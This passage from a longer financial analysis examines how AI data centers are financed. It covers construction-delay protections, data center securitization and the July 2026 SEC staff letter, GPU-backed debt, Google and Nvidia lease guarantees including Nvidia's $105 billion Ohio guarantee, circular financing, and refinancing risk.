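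Suppose an SPV has borrowed $700 million at 7% to build a $1 billion data center, so its interest is about $4 million a month. It has $50 million in contingency, and its contractor owes $150,000 a day for lateness, up to $30 million. These protections work quite differently depending on the cause and length of the delay:

| What happens | What the SPV can use | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
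| The contractor finishes six months late | $27 million of damages, against about $25 million of interest | Money for any damages it owes the tenant |
| The contractor finishes on time, but the power comes a year late | Contingency, which could just cover the $49 million of interest | Money for any other overrun |
| The tenant cancels after 180 days | What remains of the damages and contingency | Years of rent |

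A contractor usually doesn't owe damages for a delay that the electricity company caused. If the grid connection took several years, a contingency fund of this size would also run out long before it was ready. Equipment can be late too. Quinn Emanuel cites an estimate by the consulting firm Bain that it takes 8 to 24 months to arrive. The developer may then be paying damages to its tenant while trying to recover money from a utility or supplier that denies responsibility. If the tenant has already bought its chips, the chips lose value during the delay.

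A delay can also hurt a company that rents its building, as CoreWeave does in Denton, Texas. The January 2026 shareholder complaint alleges that bad weather set back the OpenAI site there by several months, and that the delays were more extensive than CoreWeave admitted.

Contractors often get extra time for severe weather, so damages from the builder may not cover a delay like this one. The customer is unlikely to cover it either, because in the contracts CoreWeave has filed, the customer's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing (Cape Fear Advisors, *CoreWeave*, 2026). If OpenAI had agreed to pay from a fixed date, as Meta did at Hyperion, OpenAI rather than CoreWeave would have borne the cost of the weather delay in Denton.

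## Securitization and the 2026 SEC staff letter

Once a data center is open and collecting rent, its owner can replace the construction debt with bonds and put the money toward its next site. Bond buyers no longer have to worry about power delays or construction cost overruns. Callahan (2026), in *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem*, notes that data centers rarely reach the securitization market before this point.

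The owner can choose between two structures. With commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), the owner keeps the building and takes out a mortgage, and a trust that holds the mortgage sells bonds. With what the market calls data center asset-backed securities (ABS), the issuer owns the building and repays the bonds from the building's operating income. In July 2026, SEC staff agreed that data center ABS are not legally "asset-backed securities," which frees their sponsors from several rules written after the 2008 financial crisis.

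### How a master trust works

In a data center ABS, the sponsor moves finished data centers into an SPV, along with their leases and customer contracts, and a manager runs them for a fee. Most of these issuers are master trusts, which can add data centers later and sell new series of notes against the larger pool, whereas a CMBS pool is fixed.

Suppose a master trust owns data centers worth $1 billion that bring in $70 million a year after running costs. It sells $550 million of senior notes and $100 million of junior notes, at an average interest rate of 6%. Interest costs $39 million a year, and the sponsor normally gets the other $31 million. If the trust had to sell everything for $600 million, the senior investors would be repaid in full, the junior investors would lose half their money, and the sponsor would lose its entire $350 million stake.

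Actual deals often have more layers. CloudHQ sold $1.2 billion of senior notes and $200 million of subordinated notes in its first deal, according to King & Spalding's *Guggenheim Leads CloudHQ's Landmark $1.4 Billion ABS Issuance* (2026). GlobalCapital's *S&P is right to keep triple-A away from data center ABS* reports that three classes of the senior notes had ratings from AAA to A. S&P rated only the A class, and the article defends S&P's caution.

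The notes usually have an anticipated repayment date about five years after the sale and a legal final maturity 25 or 30 years after it. Serverfarm's $589 million financing sets these dates at five and 30 years, according to CommercialSearch's *Serverfarm Eyes $589M Loan*. An appraiser valued its three data centers at $808 million, so the debt is 73% of their value.

Missing the anticipated repayment date isn't a default, but the interest rate typically goes up and the sponsor's surplus goes toward repaying principal. In the example, the surplus would repay the notes in about 14 more years if income held steady, ignoring the extra interest. Income could fall by 27% and the trust would still repay everything by year 30. But most hyperscale leases would end before then, so investors would be relying on renewals.

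Investors also have some protection before then. The CRE Finance Council's *Data Center E-Primer* (2026) describes triggers, which vary by deal, in deals rated by Moody's. If the debt service coverage ratio drops below 1.35, the trust holds back the sponsor's surplus, and below 1.20 it starts repaying principal early. In the example, income would have to fall by about a quarter to reach the first trigger and about a third to reach the second.

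Sponsors therefore have a strong reason to refinance on time, even though they don't have to. Notes sold in 2025 with a five-year date will need refinancing in 2030, at the end of a period of heavy AI debt maturities that starts in 2028.

### How much the market has sold

The figures through 2025 come from the CRE Finance Council, a trade group for commercial real estate lenders. The 2026 figures are JPMorgan's, as reported by 杨 in *摩根大通：AI债务发行激增，数据中心相关债券的利差持续走阔*.

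| Year | ABS | CMBS | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 2022 | $1.0 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 2023 | $5.9 billion | $2.7 billion | $8.6 billion |
| 2024 | $8.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $11.4 billion |
| 2025 (preliminary) | About $15 billion | About $11 billion | About $26 billion |
| 2026, to August | $11.6 billion | $4.9 billion | $16.5 billion |

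By August, ABS sales were ahead of their 2025 pace, while CMBS sales were well behind theirs. Other counts are higher. Apollo's *Europe's AI Buildout Is Missing a Financing Market* gives $18 billion for the first half of 2026 and $81.4 billion since 2018.

Relying on refinancing in a particular year is risky. Sales fell by 86% in 2022 as interest rates rose, and a sponsor with a repayment date that year might have found few buyers.

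Securitization also suits medium-sized projects better than giant ones. Callahan cites Barclays' estimates that the average data center ABS raises about $600 million and the average CMBS about $1.2 billion. Meta's Hyperion campus needed more than $27 billion. Barclays counts $61 billion of these securities outstanding in 2026 and considers a scenario in which the total nearly triples to $180 billion by the end of 2028.

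Investors have already become choosier. JPMorgan found that spreads on data center CMBS had widened in recent months, while the rest of the floating-rate, single-borrower market was fairly stable. Its analysts blamed heavy issuance of AI debt in other markets, along with higher borrowing against the properties.

### What the SEC staff agreed to

On July 23, 2026, the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the SEC staff whether data center ABS meet the definition of an asset-backed security in Section 3(a)(79) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. On July 29, the staff gave the answer the firm wanted. The definition covers securities backed by a "self-liquidating financial asset", such as a loan, lease or mortgage, if payments to investors depend primarily on cash from that asset.

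Since 1992, the SEC has taken "self-liquidating" to mean that an asset turns into cash within a finite time by its own terms, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations* (2026). A car loan does this because the borrower pays it off in instalments, after which the lender has nothing left to collect. A data center, by contrast, still exists when the bonds are repaid and may have gained value.

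But the definition mentions leases, and tenants' leases supply much of the income in these deals. Alston & Bird (2026) identifies this as the main reason sponsors had followed the ABS rules until then. Latham answered that investors get the income left after the manager has paid for things like power, repairs and security, not simply the rent, and that repayment therefore depends on how well someone runs a business.

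The staff agreed in a few short paragraphs without giving their own analysis. Dechert, another law firm, takes the six-day turnaround as a sign that helping data centers raise money is a priority for the staff. It also thinks the letter mostly restates a test that lawyers had applied for years to other assets, such as fiber networks and rental homes, so the staff may have answered quickly because the question was easy.

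The letter gives the staff's view and has no legal force. The SEC's commissioners have neither approved nor disapproved that view, as Stan (2026) explains in *The SEC staff agreed data centre securitisation sits outside Dodd-Frank risk retention*. The commissioners could take a different position later, and the staff could reach a different conclusion on different facts.

### Which data centers fit

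The SEC staff letter's reasoning fits a company like DataBank well. In January 2026, DataBank sold $665 million of notes backed by 36 sites with about 1,750 tenants, and running those sites requires continually finding customers, setting prices and renewing contracts.

The letter fits a single building with a single tenant less well. Cloud Capital's $520 million deal, which closed the same week as the letter, relies on one 80 MW data center in Northern Virginia with a long lease to one hyperscaler, according to W.Media's *Cloud Capital closes US$ 520 million ABS financing deal for data center* (2026). Dechert warns that deals are more likely to count as ABS if most of the income comes from long leases and the manager has few decisions to make. Many AI data centers fit this description, so it may be least clear how the letter applies to the buildings that most need financing.

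A sponsor could reply that even a very good lease doesn't bring in enough to repay five-year notes. In the example, the trust earns $350 million over five years and pays $195 million of it in interest. If it put the remaining $155 million toward principal, it would still owe about $495 million and would have to refinance or sell the building to repay that. This argument seems reasonable, but the staff's letter doesn't settle it.

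Moody's is less confident than Latham about how well buildings hold their value. When it rates these notes, it assumes that investors can recover only the value of the land at the final maturity date. Latham's legal argument holds even if the building is worth little by then, as long as it outlasts the debt, but investors need the building to keep more of its value.

### What falls away and what stays

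If a deal matches the facts in Latham's letter, these federal rules no longer apply:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Regulation RR | The sponsor keeps at least 5% of the credit risk |
| Rule 192 | Banks, sponsors and others involved avoid trades that create a serious conflict with investors, such as betting against the bonds |
| Rule 15Ga-1 | The sponsor reports demands to buy back assets that weren't as promised |
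| Rule 15Ga-2 | The issuer or underwriter discloses the findings of outside due diligence at least five business days before the first sale |

CMBS stay under all of these rules because a mortgage is a self-liquidating asset. Two bonds could therefore depend on the same building and tenant, with only one subject to the 5% rule. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *To Be Or Not To Be An ABS* (2026) raises the possibility that other property owners will drop the mortgage and issue bonds directly, though the SEC staff letter doesn't say whether that would work.

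Banks that buy the notes or lend to the trust still need to check their capital rules, which have their own definition of a securitization. Antifraud laws also apply.

Older master trusts may not benefit right away. If a trust's documents require the sponsor to keep 5%, that requirement remains until the parties amend the contract, which may need investors' consent. New trusts can leave it out. Investors and rating agencies can also require the old protections before they buy or rate the notes.

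### Will lending standards slip?

Before 2008, lenders could make bad mortgages, sell all of them to investors and lose nothing when borrowers defaulted, so Congress wanted sponsors to keep some risk. Seth Messner, a lawyer at Katten, describes the new guidance as getting around the rules that followed. Stan reports that lawyers expect sponsors to be able to hold less equity.

Latham argues that the 5% rule made little difference because sponsors typically keep 30% or more. In Advisor Perspectives' *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules* (2026), Latham partner Kevin Fingeret argues that sponsors couldn't get strong ratings if they kept less. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader adds that some deals require the sponsor to own all of the issuer's equity and treat losing that ownership as a default.

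Latham has an interest in the answer, since it has advised on nearly all of these deals, but its argument about the amount of equity is convincing. In the example, the sponsor has $350 million at stake, so a minimum of about 5% wouldn't force it to add anything. The 5% rule also hasn't kept borrowing down in CMBS, where it still applies. JPMorgan saw leverage rise there in 2026.

The rule had more effect on what sponsors could do with their stake, because it limited their ability to sell, hedge or borrow against the required 5%. Suppose the sponsor in the example borrows $330 million against its $350 million of equity, through a separate company and without a guarantee. It would then have only $20 million of its own money at risk, but the trust's accounts would look the same. Investors who want to prevent this will have to prohibit it in the contract.

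Losing Rule 192 and the due diligence disclosures could matter more than losing the 5% rule, because sponsors weren't already exceeding those requirements by a wide margin. Large investors can ask for the same information, but smaller ones may have to accept what they are offered. The damage would probably show up gradually, as higher loan-to-value ratios and weaker contracts in new trusts.

### Can GPUs be securitized?

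Stan notes that Latham's letter lists land, buildings, power and cooling equipment among the collateral but doesn't mention chips. Two weeks after the staff's reply, Nvidia announced its $500 billion financing plan with a group of large investment firms, and lawyers began discussing whether the guidance might help.

Latham's reasoning fits GPUs much less well. In the five-year GPU loan described earlier, the customer's payments repay the whole debt. By then the chips retain only 17% of their original book value, even if depreciated over six years. Most of their value has turned into cash through a fixed-term contract, much as in an equipment lease.

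A neocloud could still argue that it runs a business. It spends $60 million a year on the cluster in that example, and the customer can withhold payment if the service is poor. The argument is stronger when the contracts end before the debt matures, as they do in CoreWeave's DDTL 5.5, because someone then has to find new customers.

Lawyers disagree about how re-leasing affects whether a deal counts as an ABS. Dechert thinks that relying on a manager to re-lease or sell equipment makes a deal look more like an operating business. Akin Gump's *SEC Staff Guidance Clarifies the Exchange Act ABS Analysis* (2026) lists re-leasing and residual value among the features that may point back toward traditional ABS, and warns GPU borrowers not to assume that the letter covers them. Under Dechert's approach, a GPU bond with short customer contracts could escape the investor protections more easily than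 a safer one with long contracts.

Even if GPU bonds count as ABS, companies can still sell them. The neocloud in the example puts in 20% of the cluster's cost, so it could probably meet a 5% requirement easily. Doubts about the chips' value are a bigger obstacle. Banks and investors seem to value them less than Nvidia does, according to Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026). Neoclouds with strong customers can also borrow cheaply through ordinary loans, so they have less reason to try something new.

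No securitization backed entirely by GPUs seems to have become public by early December 2026. xAI's $3 billion of secured notes from 2025 were backed by its cluster, but they were one company's debt rather than a securitization. GPU loans have instead entered the bond market in mixed pools of equipment debt, as 정 (2026) reported in *GPU 대출까지 묶어 판다⋯AI 투자, 금융상품으로 확대*.

Wingspire, an equipment finance company, sold $407 million of these bonds in late September, with GPU loans making up about 20% of the pool. Stonebriar, another equipment lender, planned to start selling $869 million on October 14 and expected the bonds to be rated from AAA down to BBB-. About 15% of its pool was in GPU loans, and the rest was in assets such as oil and gas equipment, factory machinery and business jets. Together, the two pools contain roughly $210 million of GPU loans, about 2.5% of the size of CoreWeave's DDTL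 4.0.

The ABS rules apply to these bonds because loans and leases are plainly self-liquidating, so the bonds don't test the SEC staff's reasoning. They are also a weak test of investors' appetite for GPU risk. The asset manager Conning considers them safer than a pool of only GPU loans, because the other collateral is varied and the loans are small compared with the value of the equipment. If every GPU loan in Stonebriar's pool defaulted and lenders recovered only 40% of the money, the pool would lose about 9%, compared with 60% for a pool made up entirely of those loans. Junior investors in Stonebriar's pool would absorb the loss first.

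## Guarantees from chipmakers and large cloud companies

A developer or neocloud whose customer has weak credit can still borrow if a stronger company promises to pay when the customer doesn't. Lenders can then rely on the guarantor's credit instead of the customer's, though the guarantor lends no money itself. Google has made such promises to landlords of Fluidstack and Anthropic, and Nvidia has made much larger ones on behalf of OpenAI and several neoclouds.

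How much a guarantee helps lenders depends on which events require the guarantor to pay under the contract, the most it could owe, and when the guarantee ends.

### Google's backstops for Fluidstack

In August 2025, TeraWulf agreed to lease part of its site in western New York to Fluidstack for $3.7 billion, and Google backed $1.8 billion of the lease obligations, according to Fortune (2025). Fluidstack then leased more space, bringing contracted revenue to $6.7 billion over ten years, and Google raised its backing to $3.2 billion. In return, Google received warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

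Google's guarantee covers slightly less than half of the rent, but it matches the amount TeraWulf borrowed for the site. TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of notes in October 2025 to pay for the site, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). The notes pay 7.75% interest and are due in 2030.

That interest rate suggests bondholders still bear a lot of risk. Nvidia sold five-year notes at 4.50% in June 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), and Google could presumably borrow at a similar rate. If Google's promise covered everything, TeraWulf's notes should pay little more than that. But Google's promise starts only with the lease, so the bondholders bear the construction risk. They also need TeraWulf to find new lenders in 2030, because it won't have collected enough rent by then to repay them.

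Google made a similar deal with Cipher Mining in September 2025. It backed $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations at a former Bitcoin mine in Texas and received a 5.4% stake in Cipher. In both deals, Google received about 4% of the landlord's equity for every $1 billion it guaranteed.

This can pay well. In early November 2026, TeraWulf's market value was about $5.84 billion, so 14% of it would be worth about $820 million. That is a quarter of the amount guaranteed, or about 2.6% a year over the ten-year lease. The real figure depends on the price Google pays for the shares and how many new shares TeraWulf has issued. But if Fluidstack failed, TeraWulf's shares would probably fall sharply, and Google would lose much of its fee just as it had to start paying the rent.

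Google has since backed several more sites:

| Site | Tenant | What Google backs |
|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf, western New York | Fluidstack | $3.2 billion of lease obligations |
| Cipher, Texas | Fluidstack | $1.4 billion of lease obligations |
| TeraWulf joint venture in Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | $1.3 billion of lease obligations |
| Hut 8, Louisiana | Fluidstack, running computers for Anthropic | Rent and related obligations for 15 years |
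| TeraWulf, Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | Rent until Anthropic has an investment-grade rating |

The Abernathy figure comes from Paul, Weiss, and the Louisiana terms from Particle.news' *Hut 8 Strikes Google-Backed $7 Billion AI Data Center Deal*.

### Anthropic's leases in Kentucky

In July 2026, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease for about 401 MW at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville. The lease should bring TeraWulf about $19 billion, according to Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*. Google agreed to support the lease four months later.

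Anthropic is renting directly from TeraWulf, without a neocloud in between. It will also spend about $10 billion of its own money on servers for the site, according to the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*. That should reassure TeraWulf's lenders, since a tenant with $10 billion of equipment in a building has a strong reason to keep paying the rent.

Faisal (2026), in *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*, reported that in early December TeraWulf was preparing to sell about $5 billion of high-yield bonds for the project and add about $1 billion of equity. The total of about $6 billion is at least 50% more than the $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion in the Kentucky filing for the buildings and site infrastructure. Interest and fees during construction may explain some of the difference.

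If TeraWulf borrowed $5 billion at 7.75%, the rate on its New York notes, and repaid it evenly over 20 years, it would owe about $500 million a year. The rent averages $950 million a year, enough to cover those payments almost twice before running costs. Lenders therefore have more reason to worry about late construction and whether Anthropic will still be paying in the 2040s than about the level of the rent.

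Google's support may not last that long, because it ends once Anthropic earns an investment-grade rating. Suppose Anthropic is rated BBB- in 2029 and falls back to junk in 2031. Unless the contract reinstates Google's guarantee, the bondholders will have a junk-rated tenant and no guarantor. They could protect themselves by requiring Anthropic to earn a higher rating, or to hold its rating for several years, before Google's support ends.

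TeraWulf's shares fell 6.6% on the day of the announcement, despite Google's support. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) links the drop to worries about who pays for data centers before tenants move in. Google's promise makes it easier for TeraWulf to borrow, but the company still has to find $1 billion of equity, equal to about 17% of its market value that day.

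Google is an investor in Anthropic and supplies it with AI chips, so it has its own reasons to help Anthropic get more space for them.

### Nvidia's promises to buy unsold computing

Nvidia can also help a neocloud by agreeing to buy its unsold computing capacity. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia would do this through April 2032, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion, or about $1 billion a year. That would help if CoreWeave lost one customer, but it couldn't replace most of the company's revenue, and CoreWeave owed $25.15 billion by March 2026.

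Nvidia has since extended the idea to other neoclouds. Nvidia says it had committed $36 billion under such agreements by July 26, 2026, typically for six years. A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia agrees to rent the computing capacity from it. If the neocloud finds a customer that will pay more, it can sell the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment then shrinks, and Nvidia may get a share of the revenue.

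The agreement works like a minimum price for the neocloud's computing. The $1 billion cluster from the earlier example costs $60 million a year to run. If Nvidia promised to pay $240 million a year in the absence of other customers, that would leave $180 million a year for debt payments. With the coverage ratio of 1.3 that banks have wanted on Nvidia-backed loans, the neocloud could borrow about $583 million over five years at 6% before signing any customers. If it later found a customer paying $300 million a year, it would keep the extra $60 million, minus Nvidia's share.

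The guarantee solves the problem that lenders and customers each want the other to commit first. It also means that Nvidia may be the only certain customer of a company it sells chips to.

Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of neoclouds' data center rent, and the neoclouds have put $712 million in escrow for these guarantees. Nvidia has signed about $20 billion of data center leases in its own name that it expects to hand over to other companies. If it can't find anyone to take them, it will owe the rent for about 15 years.

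### The $105 billion guarantee in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, partly on federal land. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the site, and OpenAI will rent it. Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gives the planned size as 8 GW of computing, with 10 GW of new power generation. In August 2026, Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's obligations for the first 4.25 GW, up to $105 billion.

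Nvidia published a standard form of the contract, called a residual value guaranty, with its quarterly SEC filing. Many of the numbers are blacked out, but the main steps are clear.

The process starts if OpenAI's subsidiary becomes insolvent, or fails to pay certain lease costs and doesn't fix this in time. SB Energy must also have the right to end the lease and intend to use it. Nvidia can step in earlier and make the missed payment itself. Otherwise, it gets a set period to check the claim, during which it has to pay some of the costs, and then chooses what to do with the building:

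| Nvidia's choice | What happens | When it might suit Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it picks, becomes the tenant | It can use the building or has a customer for it |
| Find a new tenant | SB Energy tries to rent the building to someone else | Other AI companies still need space |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the building on the market | Buyers value the site and its power |
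| Let the lease end | SB Energy gets the building back | Nvidia would rather pay and leave |
| Wait | Nvidia pays certain costs for up to a year, then chooses | The market seems likely to recover |

If Nvidia doesn't take over the lease, it may owe SB Energy for the property's loss of value. Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Guarantees USD 105 Billion for OpenAI Data Center* describes the payment as the guaranteed minimum value minus what the owner recovers. The $105 billion covers nine buildings, an average of about $11.7 billion each. If OpenAI left a building guaranteed for that amount, Nvidia would owe about $4.7 billion if the owner recovered $7 billion, and nothing if the owner recovered $12 billion.

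The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI's rent. It is backing the buildings* is partly right. The size of the payment depends on what the buildings are worth, but Nvidia owes it only if OpenAI stops paying or becomes insolvent. Meta's guarantee at Hyperion differs because Meta is the tenant and can trigger it by choosing to leave.

Lenders still bear most of the construction risk. Each guarantee generally takes effect when the lease starts, and Nvidia doesn't have to cover a loss of value until the building is ready for service. The contract defines a termination payment for the period before that, but the filing doesn't disclose the amount or the conditions. The first building should be ready in Nvidia's 2029 fiscal year, which begins in early 2028.

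SB Energy must also spend OpenAI's security deposit and any debt reserve before asking Nvidia to cover certain costs, and it must pursue OpenAI's parent company and insurers at the same time as Nvidia.

The guarantee lasts up to 20 years, and its maximum amount falls as OpenAI pays its rent. It ends early if OpenAI reaches a certain credit rating or provides a letter of credit from a strong bank. It also ends if OpenAI's subsidiary terminates the lease as the lease allows. SB Energy's lenders should therefore check every way OpenAI can legally leave the lease, because Nvidia would owe them nothing in those cases.

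### Does the guarantee cover Nvidia's chips?

The guarantee covers buildings and power but not Nvidia's own chips, as reported. Under the contract, the guaranteed value consists of "data center, power, and transmission related costs." Nvidia says the guarantee covers only defined parts of the lease and power payments.

There was no reason for Nvidia's guarantee to cover the chips, because it protects a landlord that won't own them. Their exclusion therefore doesn't show that Nvidia doubts they will hold their value. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July Nvidia was also discussing $350 billion of separate financing for the chips. A better test of Nvidia's confidence would be whether it guarantees the chips' resale value for a lender that has a claim on them.

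The guarantee is large even for buildings and power, at about $25 million per megawatt of computing. Cleary Gottlieb estimates $8 million to $14 million per megawatt for a shell. SB Energy also has to pay for power plants and transmission lines, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

In July, Nvidia was considering a guarantee of about $250 billion. Fortune (2026) connects the cut to investors' concerns about circular money, but most of it seems to come from covering less capacity. If the July figure was for all 8 GW, it came to about $31 billion per gigawatt, and covering only 4.25 GW at that rate would have reduced the total to $133 billion. The final deal came to about $25 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia also has an option to support another 3.8 GW, which at the final rate would add about $94 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion.

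### What Nvidia gets in return

The campus must use Nvidia's computing systems for 20 years, with limited exceptions. At Epoch AI's typical cost of $30 million of computing hardware per megawatt, filling the first 4.25 GW would cost about $128 billion. If 70% of that went to Nvidia at its current gross margin of 75%, Nvidia would make about $67 billion in gross profit. OpenAI would probably replace the chips several times in 20 years, so the exclusive deal could be worth considerably more to Nvidia than the guarantee is likely to cost.

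OpenAI has also agreed to repay anything Nvidia has to pay out, according to the website The State of AI, which quotes Nvidia's filing. This would help Nvidia if OpenAI missed payments during a temporary cash shortage, but if OpenAI went bankrupt, Nvidia would be one of many creditors and might get little back.

### The $500 billion financing platforms

On August 10, 2026, a week before the Ohio deal, Nvidia signed memoranda of understanding with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR. The six firms plan to set up platforms that raise more than $500 billion from other investors to pay for AI data centers and chips. The computing equipment will be collateral for new debt, according to Gillespie (2026).

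Nvidia describes the $500 billion as the total that the platforms are "designed to mobilize over time". Nvidia isn't providing the money, and the firms haven't promised to lend it. The firms will decide which projects to finance, and Nvidia warns investors that the memoranda may not lead to final agreements.

*Nvidia partners with Wall Street giants to raise $500 billion* (Babu and Binnie, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia could choose to guarantee as much as a quarter of the financing, or $125 billion. The filing refers more vaguely to "limited residual-value support for a portion of specific projects", which Nvidia can choose to give or refuse.

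Lenders would want to know how a 25% backstop divides the losses. Suppose they lend $700 million against a $1 billion cluster, the borrower defaults, and they recover $400 million:

| What the backstop covers | Nvidia pays | Lenders lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $300 million |
| A quarter of any loss | $75 million | $225 million |
| The first losses, up to 25% of the cluster's cost | $250 million | $50 million |

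Nvidia could describe either of the last two as backing 25% of the deal. The one that covers the first losses would help lenders much more, and would be real evidence that Nvidia is confident its chips will keep their value.

Semafor's *Nvidia partners with lenders to finance AI infrastructure* (2026) takes the platforms as a sign that Nvidia will finance only so much of the AI boom alone. That seems right, because if Nvidia were willing to guarantee everything, it wouldn't need six partners to bring in investors who take most of the risk.

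### When the guarantor is in trouble too

OpenAI is most likely to stop paying rent if demand for AI collapses. Nvidia would then also be selling far fewer chips, and the buildings it had guaranteed would be worth less. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, because the same events that lead a lender to call on the guarantee also weaken the guarantor.

Suppose a tenant has a 20% chance of defaulting during a loan and its guarantor has a 1% chance. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both default is 0.2%. If the slump that ruins the tenant also raises the guarantor's chance of default to 10%, the chance that both default is 2%, or ten times higher. Lenders who ignored this connection, known as wrong-way risk, would charge too little. But the guarantee would still cut the lender's risk from 20% to 2%.

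The objection applies much more to Nvidia than to Google. Nvidia got about 93% of its revenue from data centers in the quarter to July 2026. Google could lose a lot of money on AI and still pay Fluidstack's rent from its advertising income.

Defenders of these guarantees can argue that the guarantor understands the market better than any bank. Nvidia sees orders for chips long before they appear in company accounts, and it says it will concentrate on "exceptional sites" where it can see customer demand. It also argues that some AI companies have plenty of customers but can't get investment-grade financing. If so, its guarantee helps finance existing demand rather than creating artificial demand.

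I would give limited weight to the first part of that argument if it came from a supplier of any other product, and I see no obvious reason to treat chips differently.

Orders show what Nvidia's customers plan to buy, but some of those customers can afford to buy only because Nvidia supports their borrowing. Telecom equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel also knew their customers well in the late 1990s, but they lent heavily to new phone and internet companies and lost large sums when many of those companies failed.

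Unlike a bank, a guarantor can also use the capacity itself. Google could easily fill 401 MW in Kentucky. Nvidia could take over a failed neocloud's cluster, since it has already committed $29 billion to rent computing for its own research, up to about $8 billion a year. The first 4.25 GW in Ohio would be much harder for Nvidia to use. Owning and running it would cost about $30 billion a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about $7 billion a year per gigawatt, and Nvidia would need to find other customers for most of it, probably in a weak market.

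### Money that goes in a circle

Critics also worry that the same money is moving between suppliers, customers and lenders. Nvidia held $99 billion of equity investments in July 2026, including stakes in companies that use its chips. In Ohio, it is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, which had already received $1 billion from OpenAI and SoftBank, according to *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026). OpenAI, the tenant, and Nvidia, the guarantor, are therefore both investors in SB Energy, the landlord.

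The earlier example shows how money could move in a circle. Suppose Nvidia invests $1.5 billion in an AI lab, and the lab spends all of it on the neocloud's five-year contract. The neocloud uses the contract to borrow $800 million and buys a $1 billion cluster, mostly from Nvidia. Nvidia reports new sales, and the neocloud reports revenue and repays the lender on time, even if the lab never finds a paying customer.

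But Nvidia would have spent $1.5 billion to sell less than $1 billion of equipment, and its shares in the lab would be worthless. It can't make money this way for long unless customers outside the circle eventually pay for AI. A guarantee is more tempting, because Nvidia gets the sale now and may not have to pay anything for years.

Circular deals can therefore hide weak demand for a while, which is dangerous for lenders who treat a signed contract as proof that customers exist. Lenders can best check for this by looking at how much of an AI lab's spending is funded by its own customers. OpenAI's revenue of about $50 billion a year is a lot of outside money, but it may not be enough to pay for everything OpenAI has agreed to rent.

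The circle also seems to account for a minority of Nvidia's sales. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, estimates that the major AI labs will contribute about 15% of its data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). That figure may leave out some chips that cloud companies buy to serve those labs.

### Can the guarantors afford it?

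Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by October 25, 2026, but the most it could owe had risen from $108.5 billion in August to $118 billion.

Its operations brought in $74.4 billion of cash in the six months to July, a rate of about $149 billion a year. Alphabet's yearly figure is probably around $200 billion, judging from its planned capital spending and near-zero free cash flow.

| Promise | Amount | Share of one year's operating cash flow |
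|---|---|---|
| Google's three 2025 backstops with stated amounts | $5.9 billion | 3% |
| Those three, plus all of Anthropic's Kentucky rent | $24.9 billion | 12% |
| Nvidia's Ohio guarantee | $105 billion | 71% |
| All of Nvidia's guarantees in October | $118 billion | 79% |
| Those, plus unsold computing and leases meant for others | $174 billion | 117% |
| Those, plus the full $125 billion option | $299 billion | 201% |

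Google can afford its guarantees. If Anthropic stopped paying its rent in Kentucky, covering it would cost Google about $950 million a year, or 0.5% of its operating cash flow.

Nvidia can manage its promises while business is good. It has about $140 billion a year left after capital spending, and it could keep most of that by pausing share buybacks and dividends. It also had $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities in July.

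Nvidia would find the Ohio guarantee much harder to cover in a slump. If its revenue fell by half and its margins and operating expenses stayed the same, it would earn about $85 billion a year after tax. But it has promised to buy $87 billion of components and manufacturing capacity in its 2028 fiscal year, about twice what it would then need. Paying for the excess would leave roughly $40 billion, so covering the full guarantee would take more than two and a half years of cash flow.

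Nvidia probably wouldn't have to pay the full Ohio guarantee at once. The nine buildings open in stages, some would still have value to other tenants, and Nvidia could take over leases and pay rent gradually. It could also borrow, although lenders would charge more in a slump. Nvidia could probably honor the guarantee even if its sales halved. It would have much more trouble if it had also used the full $125 billion option and the neoclouds were asking it to buy their unsold computing.

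## Refinancing, rising rates and who holds the debt

A guarantee protects lenders if a tenant stops paying. But even if the tenant pays every month, the borrower can default when a loan falls due and no lender will refinance it. Lenders call this refinancing risk.

Developers face refinancing risk because their early debt is short-term. Bank loans for Oracle's data centers last four years and TeraWulf's New York notes last five, while the buildings should earn rent for decades. A takeout is the longer-term debt that replaces a construction loan.

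Suppose a developer owes $700 million on a finished building that earns $90 million a year after running costs. New lenders offer a 20-year loan, but want that income to be at least 1.35 times the yearly payments. The payments therefore can't exceed about $67 million, and the size of the new loan depends on the interest rate:

| Interest rate | Largest new loan | Compared with the $700 million due |
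|---|---|---|
| 6% | $765 million | $65 million to spare |
| 8% | $655 million | $45 million short |
| 10% | $568 million | $132 million short |

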